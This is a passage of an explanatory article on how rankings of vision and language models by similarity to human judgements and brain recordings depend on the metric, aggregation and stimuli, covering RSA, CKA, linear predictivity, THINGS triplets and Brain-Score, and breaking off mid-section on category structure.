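# How stable and how gameable are rankings of AI models by similarity to human representations?

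## What is a human-likeness score, and how does it rank models?

A human-likeness score is a single number that measures how closely the internal activity of an AI model matches human judgements or recordings of brain activity. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists use these scores to find out which artificial neural networks are good models of human vision or concepts. Machine-learning researchers use them to learn which ways of building a network lead it to organise the world roughly as people do. Both groups usually score many models on the same data and rank them, then use the ranking to recommend which architecture to study, which training data to collect or which training method to prefer.

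How much we can conclude from the ranking depends on the model layer, stimuli, human data and formula used to compute the score.

### Representations and the human data

A neural network passes each input, or stimulus, such as an image or a word, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces a number called its activation. A layer's representation of a stimulus is the vector of its units' activations for that stimulus. The vectors for N stimuli form a table with N rows and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the similarity measures in use, starts from this table.

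Brain recordings fit the same format. The rows are still stimuli, and the columns are neurons, the small cubes of tissue (voxels) in a functional MRI scan, or the sensors of a magnetoencephalography (MEG) machine, which picks up the magnetic fields of neural activity. The columns of two such tables do not correspond, however. Unit 17 of one network has no counterpart in another network, let alone in a brain, and the number of columns differs too. Every score therefore needs a way to compare tables whose columns don't match.

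The other kind of human target is behaviour, mostly judgements of similarity. Much of the work on vision models draws on the THINGS collection, which *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes. The collection's behavioural part uses one photograph for each of 1,854 nameable objects. On each trial an online participant saw three photographs and clicked on the odd one out, without being told what should count as a difference. After discarding workers who answered too fast or too repetitively, Hebart and colleagues had 4,699,160 choices from 12,340 people.

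The dataset is large but sparse. The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the judgements cover less than half a percent of them. Apart from a few sets of 1,000 triplets that the researchers deliberately repeated, each triplet usually went to only one person, although each pair of objects appears about eight times, with different third objects. When a model disagrees with the one recorded answer, nobody can tell from that triplet alone whether the model differs from people in general or just from that participant.

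The repeated triplets are used to estimate the noise ceiling, the highest score that disagreement among people allows. Some triplets, such as cat, dog and candelabra, have an obvious answer, but others, such as knife, table and candelabra, split the participants. Hebart and colleagues took the share of people who made the most common choice for each repeated triplet and averaged over the set, which gave between 67.7% and 68.9% depending on the set. This slightly overstates the ceiling, because the most common choice in a small sample is partly due to chance. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, instead predicted each participant's answer from the majority of the others and got 67.8%. Guessing gets a third of the triplets right, which leaves about 34 percentage points between chance and the ceiling.

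Carelessness explains only part of the missing third. People who saw the same triplet again 16 to 20 trials later repeated their choice 86.3% of the time. Memory may have helped them, so this figure is an upper bound on their consistency, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement is between people who each choose fairly consistently. A model that scores at the ceiling matches participants' pooled choices but could still match many individuals poorly.

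Other behavioural datasets are far smaller. In the multi-arrangement task, participants drag images around a screen until the distances between the images reflect their similarity. Two datasets that recur in this literature have 20 participants each, with 118 and 144 images per set.

Brain datasets have many images and very few people. THINGS includes fMRI recordings from three participants, who saw 8,740 images of 720 objects, and MEG recordings from four others, who saw 22,448 images of all 1,854 objects. The noise ceiling here is the share of the variance in a response that recurs when the same image is shown again. It is higher when responses are averaged over repeats than for single showings, and reaches as much as 80% in early visual cortex for test images that each participant saw twelve times. Hebart and colleagues found that the structure of people's similarity judgements corresponds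 mostly to activity in higher visual cortex, so a model could match the judgements well and early visual areas badly, or the reverse. Some studies that compare models with brains use monkeys, typically with recordings from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

### Four scores

Let X be the table of model representations and Y the table for the brain area or any other system, with the same stimuli in the same rows.

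Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed in 2008, avoids matching columns by comparing distances between stimuli. For each system the researcher computes the distance between the representations of every pair of stimuli and writes the results into a dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. The score is the correlation between the entries of the two matrices:

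RSA(X, Y) = corr( Dᵢⱼ(X), Dᵢⱼ(Y) ), over all pairs of stimuli i < j.

If a model and a brain area both place cats and dogs close together and far from candelabras, the score is high. The formula does not specify which distance to use within each system or which correlation to use between them. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used one minus Pearson's correlation for the distances and Spearman's rank correlation for the comparison, but Euclidean distances are also common. Human judgements can replace Y, since a table of judged dissimilarities is already a dissimilarity matrix.

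Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works with similarities. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare networks with networks. First subtract from each column its mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The numerator looks like a comparison of units with units, but it equals the sum of the entrywise products of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and those two matrices hold the dot products between stimuli. Linear CKA is thus the normalised overlap of two stimulus-by-stimulus similarity matrices. It runs from 0 to 1, and the directions in which activations vary most dominate it. Kornblith and colleagues also tested a nonlinear version and got similar results in most experiments.

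Linear predictivity takes the other route and fits a map from one system to the other. With centred columns, the fraction of variance in Y that a linear regression on X explains is

R² = 1 − min over B of ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖².

As written, this measures fit on the same stimuli that determined the weights B. With 118 images and a layer of 2,000 units, a regression can almost always reproduce the data perfectly, whatever the network has learned. Researchers therefore fit B on some stimuli, usually with a penalty on large weights, and score the predictions on others. Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks vision models by their match to the brain, uses this kind of regularised regression.

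The fourth score, odd-one-out accuracy, applies directly to the THINGS triplets. For each triplet the researcher computes the cosine similarity of the three pairs of representations,

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ / ( ‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖ ),

finds the most similar pair and takes the remaining image as the model's odd one out. The accuracy is the share of triplets in which this image is also the human choice. Suppose the cosines are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for cat and candelabra and 0.2 for dog and candelabra: the model's odd one out is the candelabra. A slim lead of 0.31 over 0.30 would count exactly as much.

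Such a score is a zero-shot evaluation if it takes the representations as they are, with nothing fitted to human data. The alternative is linear probing. Here the researcher multiplies every representation by a matrix W, converts the three similarities in a triplet into choice probabilities,

p(a and b are the pair) = exp(Sₐᵦ) / [sum of exp(S) over the three pairs],

and adjusts W until the human choices become as probable as possible, again with a penalty to restrain the weights. The test uses triplets of objects that played no part in the fitting. Probing gives a network credit for information that is present but weighted differently than in people. It also adds a great many free parameters: for a layer of 2,000 units W has four million entries, nearly as many as there are judgements in THINGS.

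### What each score ignores

The formulas differ most in which changes to a representation leave the score unchanged. Three such changes matter here. A rotation turns all the stimulus points together without changing the distances between them. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and squash others, which changes distances, but it loses no information because another linear map can undo it.

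| Score | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distances | same | same | can change |
| RSA, Pearson correlation distances | can change | same | can change |
| Linear CKA | same | same | can change |
| Linear predictivity, no penalty | same | same | same if applied to the model, can change if applied to the brain data |
| Odd-one-out accuracy, zero-shot with cosine | same | same | can change |

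The invariances of RSA, in the second row, depend on which distance it uses, as Klabunde and colleagues point out. Pearson's correlation, for example, subtracts the mean across units from each vector, and that mean depends on the orientation of the axes. The invariance listed for linear predictivity is exact only without a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty favors units with large activations, because they need only small weights. The same is largely true of linear probing, where W could undo any invertible map of the model's activations if there were no penalty.

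There is a reasonable argument that a score should ignore invertible linear maps, since a network computes exactly the same thing if you multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by the inverse of A. Kornblith and colleagues agree that the computation is unchanged, but argue that a score should not ignore all such maps because training by gradient descent is sensitive to them. They also argue that the relative size of directions carries information, because networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variance). They prove that if a score ignores every invertible linear map, and a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, then all representations of full rank get the same score and cannot be ranked. In practice, linear predictivity avoids this problem by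 using held-out stimuli and penalties, but the score then depends on how the researcher splits the stimuli and sets the penalty.

RSA and CKA, by contrast, are close relatives. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, gives the exact condition. Take squared Euclidean distances for the dissimilarity matrix D, and let K be the matrix of dot products between stimuli. Then

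Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

Centring both matrices makes every row and column sum to zero. The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centring removes them, and the centred D equals −2 times the centred K. If systems are compared by cosine similarity, the factor −2 cancels, and centred RSA and linear CKA give the same number.

Without the centring, CKA and RSA can disagree noticeably. Williams constructs a case with three stimuli in two dimensions in which CKA is 0 while uncentred RSA is about one third, the lowest value it can take for three points in the plane. The equivalence also does not hold for versions of RSA that use Spearman's correlation, which are common in work on human judgements. A paper that reports "RSA" may therefore be reporting a score equivalent to CKA or a quite different one.

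High predictivity means that the model carries the information needed to reconstruct the brain recordings, whereas a high RSA or CKA score means that the model and the brain arrange the stimuli in a similar shape. A large network with rich features could easily predict the recordings well without arranging the stimuli as the brain does. In *Mind over metrics*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, Williams stresses that predictivity is also asymmetric, since a network may predict a brain area well even if the brain area predicts the network poorly.

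### From a ranking to advice

Models are ranked by sorting their scores. To compare two rankings of the same models, researchers compute a rank correlation, Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Explaining what causes the order is harder, and the best-known example is *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022).

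One study compared representations from a large and varied set of pretrained vision models, mostly taken from the final layers, with the 1.46 million THINGS judgements then available. As a check, it also used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the models with the two multi-arrangement datasets. Better image classifiers were hardly more human-like. Across all models, zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy had a correlation of only 0.099 with accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-classification benchmark.

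Comparisons within controlled subsets suggested that the training objective mattered more than the architecture. Odd-one-out accuracy differed substantially among networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but had different objectives. It was similar among networks with different architectures and the same objective, even though their ImageNet accuracies varied a good deal. The number of parameters made no visible difference. Among self-supervised models, which learn without labels, two that contrast matching with non-matching images (SimCLR and MoCo-v2) had higher odd-one-out accuracy than three that use only matching images, although those three did better on ImageNet. After linear probing, the highest-ranked models were those trained on pairs of images and text and a very large vision transformer trained on JFT-3B, a huge proprietary image dataset.

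Training data and objective matter more than architecture or scale. Image/text models trained on anything from 400 million to 6.6 billion images scored about the same, so more data of the same sort would probably not close the remaining gap. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore suggested additional forms of supervision. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) still cites their conclusion about data and objective, along with later work on brains and behaviour, as the common finding.

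The broad pattern has better support than a leaderboard alone would give it, because the controlled subsets hold some factors fixed and three human datasets agree on it. The exact order of the models is less certain. Zero-shot and probed accuracies correlated at 0.774 for the embedding layer, so probing preserved much of the order but changed some of it. For image/text models, probing changed the relation to ImageNet accuracy from negative to slightly positive. The order also varied with the kind of object. On triplets about vehicles, a group of ResNets had the best zero-shot accuracy and image/text models were among the worst. For supervised ImageNet models, the reported zero-shot accuracy was the better result from two layers, which is a reasonable rule but gives those models two attempts.

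In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) ranked 77 open-weight language models on 128 of the THINGS concepts, presented as words. They asked each model about 35,000 questions of the form "which of these two is most similar to this one", fitted a 30-dimensional map of the concepts to its answers, and compared that map with one derived from the human odd-one-out choices. Their main score, Procrustes R², is the share of variance in the human map that the model's map explains after the best rotation, scaling and shift. They therefore inferred both the human and the model representations from behaviour, without using the models' activations.

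Instruction tuning, the later training stage that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of the score in a regression that included all the design features. Its coefficient was 0.13, compared with roughly 0.05 for the width of the internal layers and 0.04 for context length. Parameter count alone had a correlation of 0.45 with the score, but it explained nothing more once the other features were included. Training on images as well as text was associated with lower scores, whereas image/text models did well in the vision study, though the two studies used different models, tasks and scores. The features ranked in largely the same order on a second set of 213 emotion words, and CKA and RSA agreed closely with the main score.

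This advice is weaker than it looks because the evidence is correlational, as Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge. The score is also calculated from models' answers to prompts, and instruction tuning, the leading ingredient, makes models better at answering prompts. Scores on a test of instruction-following correlated at 0.68 with human-likeness. Some of the benefit may therefore come from cleaner answers, with little change in the underlying concepts. Studdiford and colleagues defend prompting because it gives models and people the same kind of test, and because no general method exists for picking comparable layers across model families. Both points are fair, but neither shows whether the benefit comes from cleaner answers or from changes in the concepts. The revised paper also gives reason for caution about reading the ranking as a measure of progress, since GPT-5.4 scored below some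 open models with much weaker benchmark results, while FastText, a far smaller system that assigns each word one fixed vector, scored notably high.

### How a ranking can go wrong

Rankings like these face three separate threats, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Near-ties are the simplest problem for a ranking. After probing, all the image/text and JFT models in the vision study had odd-one-out accuracies between 60% and 61.5%, about four fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling. When scores are this close, which model comes first may depend on the sample of objects or on the fitting. More judgements do not necessarily help, since Avitan and Golan found in simulations that linear probing often selects the wrong model even with millions of judgements.

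A second threat is that rankings depend on analysis choices. Even when the gaps between models are large and perfectly repeatable, the order can change if researchers use CKA instead of regression, a different layer, or a different set of images. Repeating the same analysis on more data will only confirm the same order. Partly for this reason, Williams's essay in The Transmitter recommends reporting several metrics and criticises ranking models on a single leaderboard.

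The third, manipulation, concerns scores that change for reasons unrelated to human-likeness. The matrix trick above can change a network's RSA, CKA and zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy without changing its outputs. Someone might exploit this on purpose. Scores can also change by accident when a routine engineering decision rescales some directions of a layer. Developers can also unintentionally weaken the link between the score and what it was meant to measure by keeping whichever model scores best, which is known as the Goodhart effect.

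## How much does the ranking change when only the metric changes?

Changing only the metric can reverse the ranking of two models, even with the same stimuli and human data. An example with four stimuli shows this. The invented numbers below are the distances between each pair, for a group of people and for two models.

| Pair | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
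| Humans | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Model A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Model B | 1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2 |

By the human distances, the four stimuli form two tight pairs that are far apart, and they fit on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6. Model A reproduces only one of the pairs: stimuli 1 and 2 are close together, but stimuli 3 and 4 are nearly as far from each other as from the other two. Model B's distances also fit on a line, at 1, 0, 2.9 and 4.9, which is roughly the human layout with stimuli 1 and 2 swapped and the middle gap narrowed.

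Four stimuli form four triplets, and model A picks the same odd one out as humans in all of them. Its margin is smallest in the two triplets that contain both 3 and 4, where it pairs 3 with 4 because their distance is 4.9 and the next smallest is 5. Model B matches humans in three triplets. Its error is on stimuli 1, 3 and 4, where it pairs 1 with 3, at a distance of 1.9, instead of 3 with 4, at a distance of 2. Odd-one-out accuracy therefore ranks A above B, 100% to 75%.

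RSA with Pearson's correlation ranks B above A, at about 0.72 against 0.62, because it uses the size of every distance. People put 3 and 4 much closer together than an average pair, but A puts them slightly further apart than its average pair, which lowers its score enough to lose the lead. The triplet score depends only on which distance in each triplet is smallest. A therefore gets full credit for matching the human order even where its distances are 4.9 and 5 and the human distances are 1 and 5. B gets no credit for one triplet because of a difference of 0.1.

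The order of A and B can change even within RSA, depending on which correlation is used. Spearman's correlation replaces the distances with their ranks, and A then leads by 0.84 to 0.62, because its 4.9 is the second-smallest of its six distances. A also leads under Kendall's rank correlation, which counts how often two lists order a pair of entries the same way. Published studies use all three versions.

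Both orders are valid. Model A better predicts which item people would set aside, while model B better predicts how much more alike people find some things than others.

### Dozens of metrics, little agreement

Disagreement between metrics is widespread when they rank real models. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) analysed scores from Brain-Score. Brain-Score's neural metrics compare models with recordings from four areas of the primate visual system (V1, V2, V4 and IT, from early to late), and its behavioural metrics compare them with how humans or monkeys classify images. For the 80 models with complete scores on 69 metrics, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.198, and some pairs of metrics had a negative correlation. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, two metrics with that average correlation would put a given pair of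 models in the same order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Related metrics agreed more closely than that. Behavioural measures correlated strongly with each other, especially when they shared a dataset, and the metrics for V4 and for IT were more consistent within their group than with the other metrics.

Ahlert and colleagues also added two metrics from outside Brain-Score: odd-one-out accuracy on the THINGS triplets, and the overlap between the image regions a model relies on and the regions people attend to. Attention overlap did not correlate significantly with any other metric. Odd-one-out accuracy is a behavioural measure, but it correlated more with the V1 metrics than with the IT metrics or other behavioural metrics. This is surprising because Hebart and colleagues found that people's similarity judgements correspond mostly to activity in higher visual cortex.

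The limitations described in the paper's appendix are good reasons not to rely heavily on the V1 result. Only 42 models had scores on all the metrics in this comparison, and 25 of them come from three families (13 are variants of MobileNetV2). Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Ahlert and colleagues were not certain that they had matched every model's weights correctly across the datasets.

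The figure of 0.198 has a different limitation. Each Brain-Score metric comes with its own images and its own neural or behavioral data, so two metrics usually differ in much more than their formula. A V1 metric and a test of human classification errors could correlate weakly even if both used the same formula. *Conclusions about neural network to brain alignment are profoundly impacted by the similarity measure* (Soni, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of the formula alone. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) cites it, together with Ahlert and colleagues, as evidence that different alignment measures rank models inconsistently.

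### Averaging the metrics into one score

A leaderboard needs one number per model, so its designers have to choose how to combine metrics that disagree. When Ahlert and colleagues did their analysis, Brain-Score took the plain average of a model's neural and behavioural scores. The neural score was itself the average over the four brain areas.

A plain average gives more weight to whichever component varies more from model to model. If two components are unrelated and one has three times the spread of the other, the wider one supplies nine tenths of the variance of the average, because variance grows with the square of the spread. It therefore largely determines the ranking. Something like this happened on Brain-Score, where Ahlert and colleagues found that behavioural scores explained 95% of the variance in the overall score and neural scores only 33%. (The shares add up to more than 100%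 because the two kinds of score are correlated.) The top two models on the leaderboard ranked 71st and 75th on the neural scores.

Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways to combine the scores. When they rescaled every metric to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before averaging, the resulting order correlated at 0.92 with the original. Ranking the models on each metric and averaging the ranks gave a correlation of only 0.47. They describe the resulting differences as arguably not dramatic, which seems too mild for a correlation of 0.47 between two summaries of the same scores. They do warn that the effects could be large for studies that correlate brain-likeness with something else, such as architecture or training data.

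Rescaling scores and averaging ranks both have drawbacks. Rescaled scores depend on which other models are in the pool, so a model's score can change when someone submits a different model. Rescaling also failed to give the neural scores equal weight, because a few extreme neural scores inflated the standard deviation and left the remaining models' scores close together. Averaging ranks avoids that problem but discards the size of the gaps, so a lead of a thousandth of a point counts as much as a large one, just as it does in a triplet.

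Missing results complicate all of these rules. Most models on the leaderboard had nonzero scores on 50, 33, 30 or just 5 of the 51 metrics, presumably because developers did not rerun their models each time Brain-Score added tests.

Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, built a composite of a different kind. They tested 32 vision networks for 15 effects known from psychology and neuroscience. One is Weber's law, by which the perceived size of a change depends on its proportion to the original and not on its absolute amount. Another is the global advantage, people's greater sensitivity to the overall shape of a figure than to its local parts. Each test gives an effect strength between −1 and 1, where a negative value means that the network shows the opposite of the human or monkey effect. The composite adds up the distances between the network's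 values and the brain's, with a double penalty for negative values, and converts the total into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + sum of the distances).

No network was the best on every property. Among networks trained on ImageNet, Weber's law was common in convolutional networks and absent from all the vision transformers, while only the standard vision transformers came close to the human global advantage. A researcher who tested only one of these effects would therefore recommend either convolutional networks or standard vision transformers, depending on which effect they chose.

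Rajesh and colleagues report that their ranking stayed similar when they changed the size of the penalty. The choice of properties probably matters more. Eight of the 15 properties come in closely related pairs, with two tests each for how responses to several objects combine, sparseness, occlusion and 3D shape. Each of these topics therefore counts twice, while Weber's law counts once.

The studies also differ in their practical advice about architecture. Rajesh and colleagues concluded that architecture had a stronger effect on brain-like properties than training data or training method, whereas Muttenthaler and colleagues found that it made little difference to the match with human similarity judgements. Both conclusions can be right, because the first concerns carefully constructed pairs of images that isolate a single effect and the second concerns judgements of ordinary photographs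 of objects. Neither supports a general claim about whether architecture makes networks more human-like.

### Choosing a metric by its link to behaviour

One way to choose between metrics would be to find the one that best reflects what the models do. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) looked for it in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* by comparing 19 vision models with each other, without using human or brain data.

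Bo and colleagues showed the models the same images and scored how similar each pair was with eight metrics, mostly using the layer just before the output. To measure behaviour, they trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and recorded its answers on new images. They then compared the answers of each pair of models in several ways, such as whether both models got the same images wrong or confused the same categories. For each of 20 datasets, this produced one table of representational similarities per metric and a table of behavioural similarities, which they correlated.

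| Metric | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA (Kendall's correlation) | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.22 |

Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after fitting one representation to another using only rotation, scaling and shifts, as Studdiford and colleagues did. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted combinations of units in each system that correlate most strongly, and is unaffected by any invertible linear map. Metrics that preserve the overall shape of a representation thus did better than metrics that allow it to be stretched. Bo and colleagues attribute linear predictivity's weak result to its flexibility, since a regression on a trained network can predict the activations of an untrained one quite well, although the two networks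 behave nothing alike.

Here only the formula changes, while the models and stimuli stay the same, so this is better evidence about the formula's effect than the Brain-Score correlations. The average correlation was 0.58 between the representational metrics and 0.85 between the behavioural measures, which compare the models' answers. So the representational metrics agree much more than 0.198 would suggest, but less than the behavioural measures do.

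The table is less clearly useful for ranking strong models. The set included untrained versions of four architectures. Trained and untrained networks behave so differently that any metric that can detect training will correlate well with behaviour. Procrustes distance separated the trained from the untrained models by 3.73 standard deviations on average, and linear predictivity by only 0.55. This difference between the metrics may account for much of the gap between 0.70 and 0.30, but it hardly matters on a leaderboard where every serious contender is well trained. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only coarse distinctions, that their results assume a linear readout, and that a different way of turning activations into choices might favour other metrics.

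Other tests favour other metrics. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) compares metrics by how well they separate families of models. Among metrics that fit a map between two systems, soft matching separated the families best, followed by Procrustes alignment and then linear predictivity. Soft matching pairs up individual units but allows partial matches. RSA, which fits no map, also separated the families well. Bo and colleagues likewise found that soft matching told architectures apart best, at 1.61 standard deviations, but their behavioural measures barely distinguished the architectures, with the best averaging 0.61. A metric can therefore be good at detecting a difference between convolutional networks and transformers that has little effect on how the models classify images.

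In a NeurIPS workshop paper, Acosta, Conwell and colleagues tested metrics against cortical anatomy and concluded that first-order metrics do best. These compare responses directly, without first converting them into distances between stimuli. Behaviour, model family and anatomy are all reasonable criteria for judging a metric, but they don't all lead to the same choice of metric.

Prioritising behaviour makes obvious sense when the aim is a model that acts like a person, but behaviour is a weaker guide when the aim is to explain how the brain produces it. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, point out that two systems with very different internal representations can produce the same outputs. A metric that exactly reproduced behavioural similarity would add nothing to a comparison of answers, and Bo and colleagues accept that a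 good metric need not do so.

### Do better classifiers become more or less brain-like?

Changing the metric can also reverse a trend across a whole set of models. In early Brain-Score results, models with higher ImageNet accuracy also had higher scores, although the trend flattened among the most accurate models. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) found the opposite trend when comparing only the information needed for a classification task.

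Their metric, decision variable correlation, starts with two categories, such as cars and planes. The researchers reduce every system's representation to the same number of dimensions, then find the direction in each that best separates the two categories. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable. A system could easily mistake a car near the middle for a plane. The researchers then take the images of a single category and correlate their positions in one system with their positions in the other. Two systems that both classify perfectly can still have a low correlation if different cars are hard for each to distinguish from planes. The final score averages over all categories and pairs.

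Noise in the recordings would lower this correlation even between identical systems, so Qian and colleagues correct for it. They split the neurons or units of each system into two halves and compute

corrected correlation = r(cross) / r(self),

where r(cross) is the geometric mean of the four correlations between a half of one system and a half of the other, and r(self) is the geometric mean of the two correlations between halves of the same system. The noisier a system is, the less its halves agree and the larger the correction.

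The brain data came from two macaques that viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object, with 100 neurons recorded from V4 and IT in each animal. The monkeys' decision variables correlated at about 0.57 with each other. For 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation with the monkeys averaged 0.29 and was lower for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy (r = −0.70). Adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to fool it, did not raise the correlation, which averaged 0.27 for nine such models. Thirteen models trained on larger datasets averaged 0.24.

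So a laboratory choosing a model of visual cortex would pick a recent high-accuracy network by one criterion and something closer to the older, weaker networks by the other. The comparison with Brain-Score is not controlled, since the early Brain-Score results involve other models and additional data. The sample is also small, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, with two animals and few neurons, and objects such as cars may not matter to monkeys as they do to people. But a correlation of −0.70 across 43 models is too strong to be explained by a few nearly tied models swapping ranks, and it makes it hard to maintain that more accurate networks are in general more brain-like.

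### Several kinds of likeness, or faulty metrics?

Ahlert and colleagues conclude that alignment with human perception has several dimensions and that the metrics measure different ones. They note that this conclusion depends on all the metrics being sound. If some are not, part of the disagreement among the metrics is error.

The four-stimulus example supports the view that there are several dimensions, because better data would not remove the reversal. The opposite results for Weber's law and the global advantage also support it. In Bo and colleagues' comparison, metrics based on similarities between stimuli were close together, and metrics that map individual units onto each other formed a separate group. Random error would not group metrics by their mathematics in this way, although a flaw that several metrics share could.

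There is also good evidence that some metrics are flawed. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that standard CKA becomes unreliable when a representation has many more features than there are stimuli, as is usual with brain data. If two systems have random, unrelated activations and enough units, any two stimuli are almost uncorrelated within each system. Both similarity matrices then have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so they look alike and CKA is high. For N stimuli and d units in each system, the expected score is roughly d / (d + N), which is about 0.95 with 100 stimuli and 2,000 units. A high CKA score in this setting is therefore not evidence that a model is human-like.

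*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* demonstrates a different weakness in RSA: two systems can have a high RSA score while classifying objects in qualitatively different ways, if the image set contains certain confounds. For example, if images with similar shapes also tend to have similar textures, a system that responds only to shape and one that responds only to texture will produce similar distances between images. For regression, Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, argue from a controlled experiment on Brain-Score data that good predictions of IT activity are not a good measure of alignment. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case in which the most predictive models did not match key properties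 of the neural circuit they were meant to model.

The CKA result shows an error in the score itself, which a correction can reduce, whereas the objections to RSA and regression concern what people infer from the score. A regression score can accurately measure how well a model predicts IT, and a shape-based and a texture-based system really do arrange those particular images alike. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance reflect what a linear readout could extract from a system and were not designed to establish that two systems share a mechanism.

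Noise also lowers correlations between metrics, which the debate tends to overlook. If two metrics measure exactly the same thing but only 60% of the variance in each is repeatable, they will correlate at about 0.6. Ahlert and colleagues report no correction for this, so some of the disagreement they found may come from noise rather than from a second dimension or a faulty formula.

Researchers can settle some of these disputes case by case, as Qian and colleagues show. Earlier studies had used Cohen's kappa, which measures whether two observers make errors on the same images more often than chance would predict. Those studies found very little consistency between models and humans, far more between models than between humans, and more human-like behaviour in models trained on large datasets. All three findings conflict with the results from decision variable correlation, so the two metrics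 seemed to measure different things.

Qian and colleagues then applied Cohen's kappa to their own monkey data, using a standard cross-validated classifier to obtain the decisions. Most of the conflict disappeared. Kappa was 0.23 on average between models and 0.22 between the monkeys, and models that scored well on one metric tended to score well on the other. They traced the earlier results to two causes. The original procedure derived a model's answer by combining the probabilities of related ImageNet categories, which gave many networks the same strong preference for certain answers and so made them look alike. Kappa also has a ceiling that depends on accuracy. If the accuracies of two observers differ by d, kappa cannot exceed

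(1 − d)² / (1 + d²).

The highest possible kappa is about 0.45 when a model's accuracy differs from people's by 30 percentage points, and 0.2 when it differs by 50. A model that is much worse than people at recognising distorted images must therefore get a low kappa, even if it judges them in a similar way. This may also explain why models trained on more data seemed more human-like, since they were more accurate on those images.

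In this case, the apparent second dimension came largely from the decoder and from differences in accuracy. Disagreements between metrics may not all be artefacts, but this result suggests first running both metrics on the same stimuli with the same readout, and talking about separate dimensions only if the metrics still disagree.

### When metrics agree

CKA and RSA both supported Studdiford and colleagues' Procrustes-based ranking, which is reassuring about the choice of metric but not very surprising. RSA and CKA are closely related, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that near-perfect linear CKA guarantees a correspondingly good Procrustes alignment. Because these metrics had limited room to disagree, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

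Agreement between RSA and linear predictivity is more informative. *Contravariance Theory* shows that high linear similarity does not guarantee a high RSA score, even for networks trained on hard tasks, so a model could easily lead on one metric and not the other. The fMRI benchmark of Höfling and colleagues compares 47 image and video models with the brains of ten people watching short clips. The V-JEPA 2 family of self-supervised video models had the highest overall scores on both metrics, so switching between them did not change which family came first, at least for these people and clips.

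## How much does the ranking depend on which stimuli are shown?

Changing only the stimuli can move a score from near the top of its range to near the bottom. Most stimulus sets mix many kinds of object. Almost every competent vision model separates dogs from cars, so any two such models will look alike on a set full of both, though they may look quite different on a set of dogs alone. The evidence suggests that the models' ranking is somewhat less sensitive to the choice of stimuli than their scores are.

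### Category means and individual deviations

If the images in a set fall into categories, a model's representation of each image is the average for its category plus a deviation particular to that image. For a photograph of a dog, the average captures whatever the model's dog representations have in common, and the deviation reflects the breed, pose, lighting and background. For the whole set,

X = M + W,

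where each row of M is a category mean and each row of W is a deviation. The matrix of dot products between images becomes

XXᵀ = MMᵀ + WWᵀ + MWᵀ + WMᵀ.

Each entry of MMᵀ depends only on the categories of the two images, so all dog-car pairs share one value, all dog-dog pairs share another, and the matrix consists of uniform blocks. When the category means are far apart, MMᵀ is much larger than the other terms. When all the images come from one category, the rows of M are identical and the centring step in CKA removes them, which leaves only WWᵀ.

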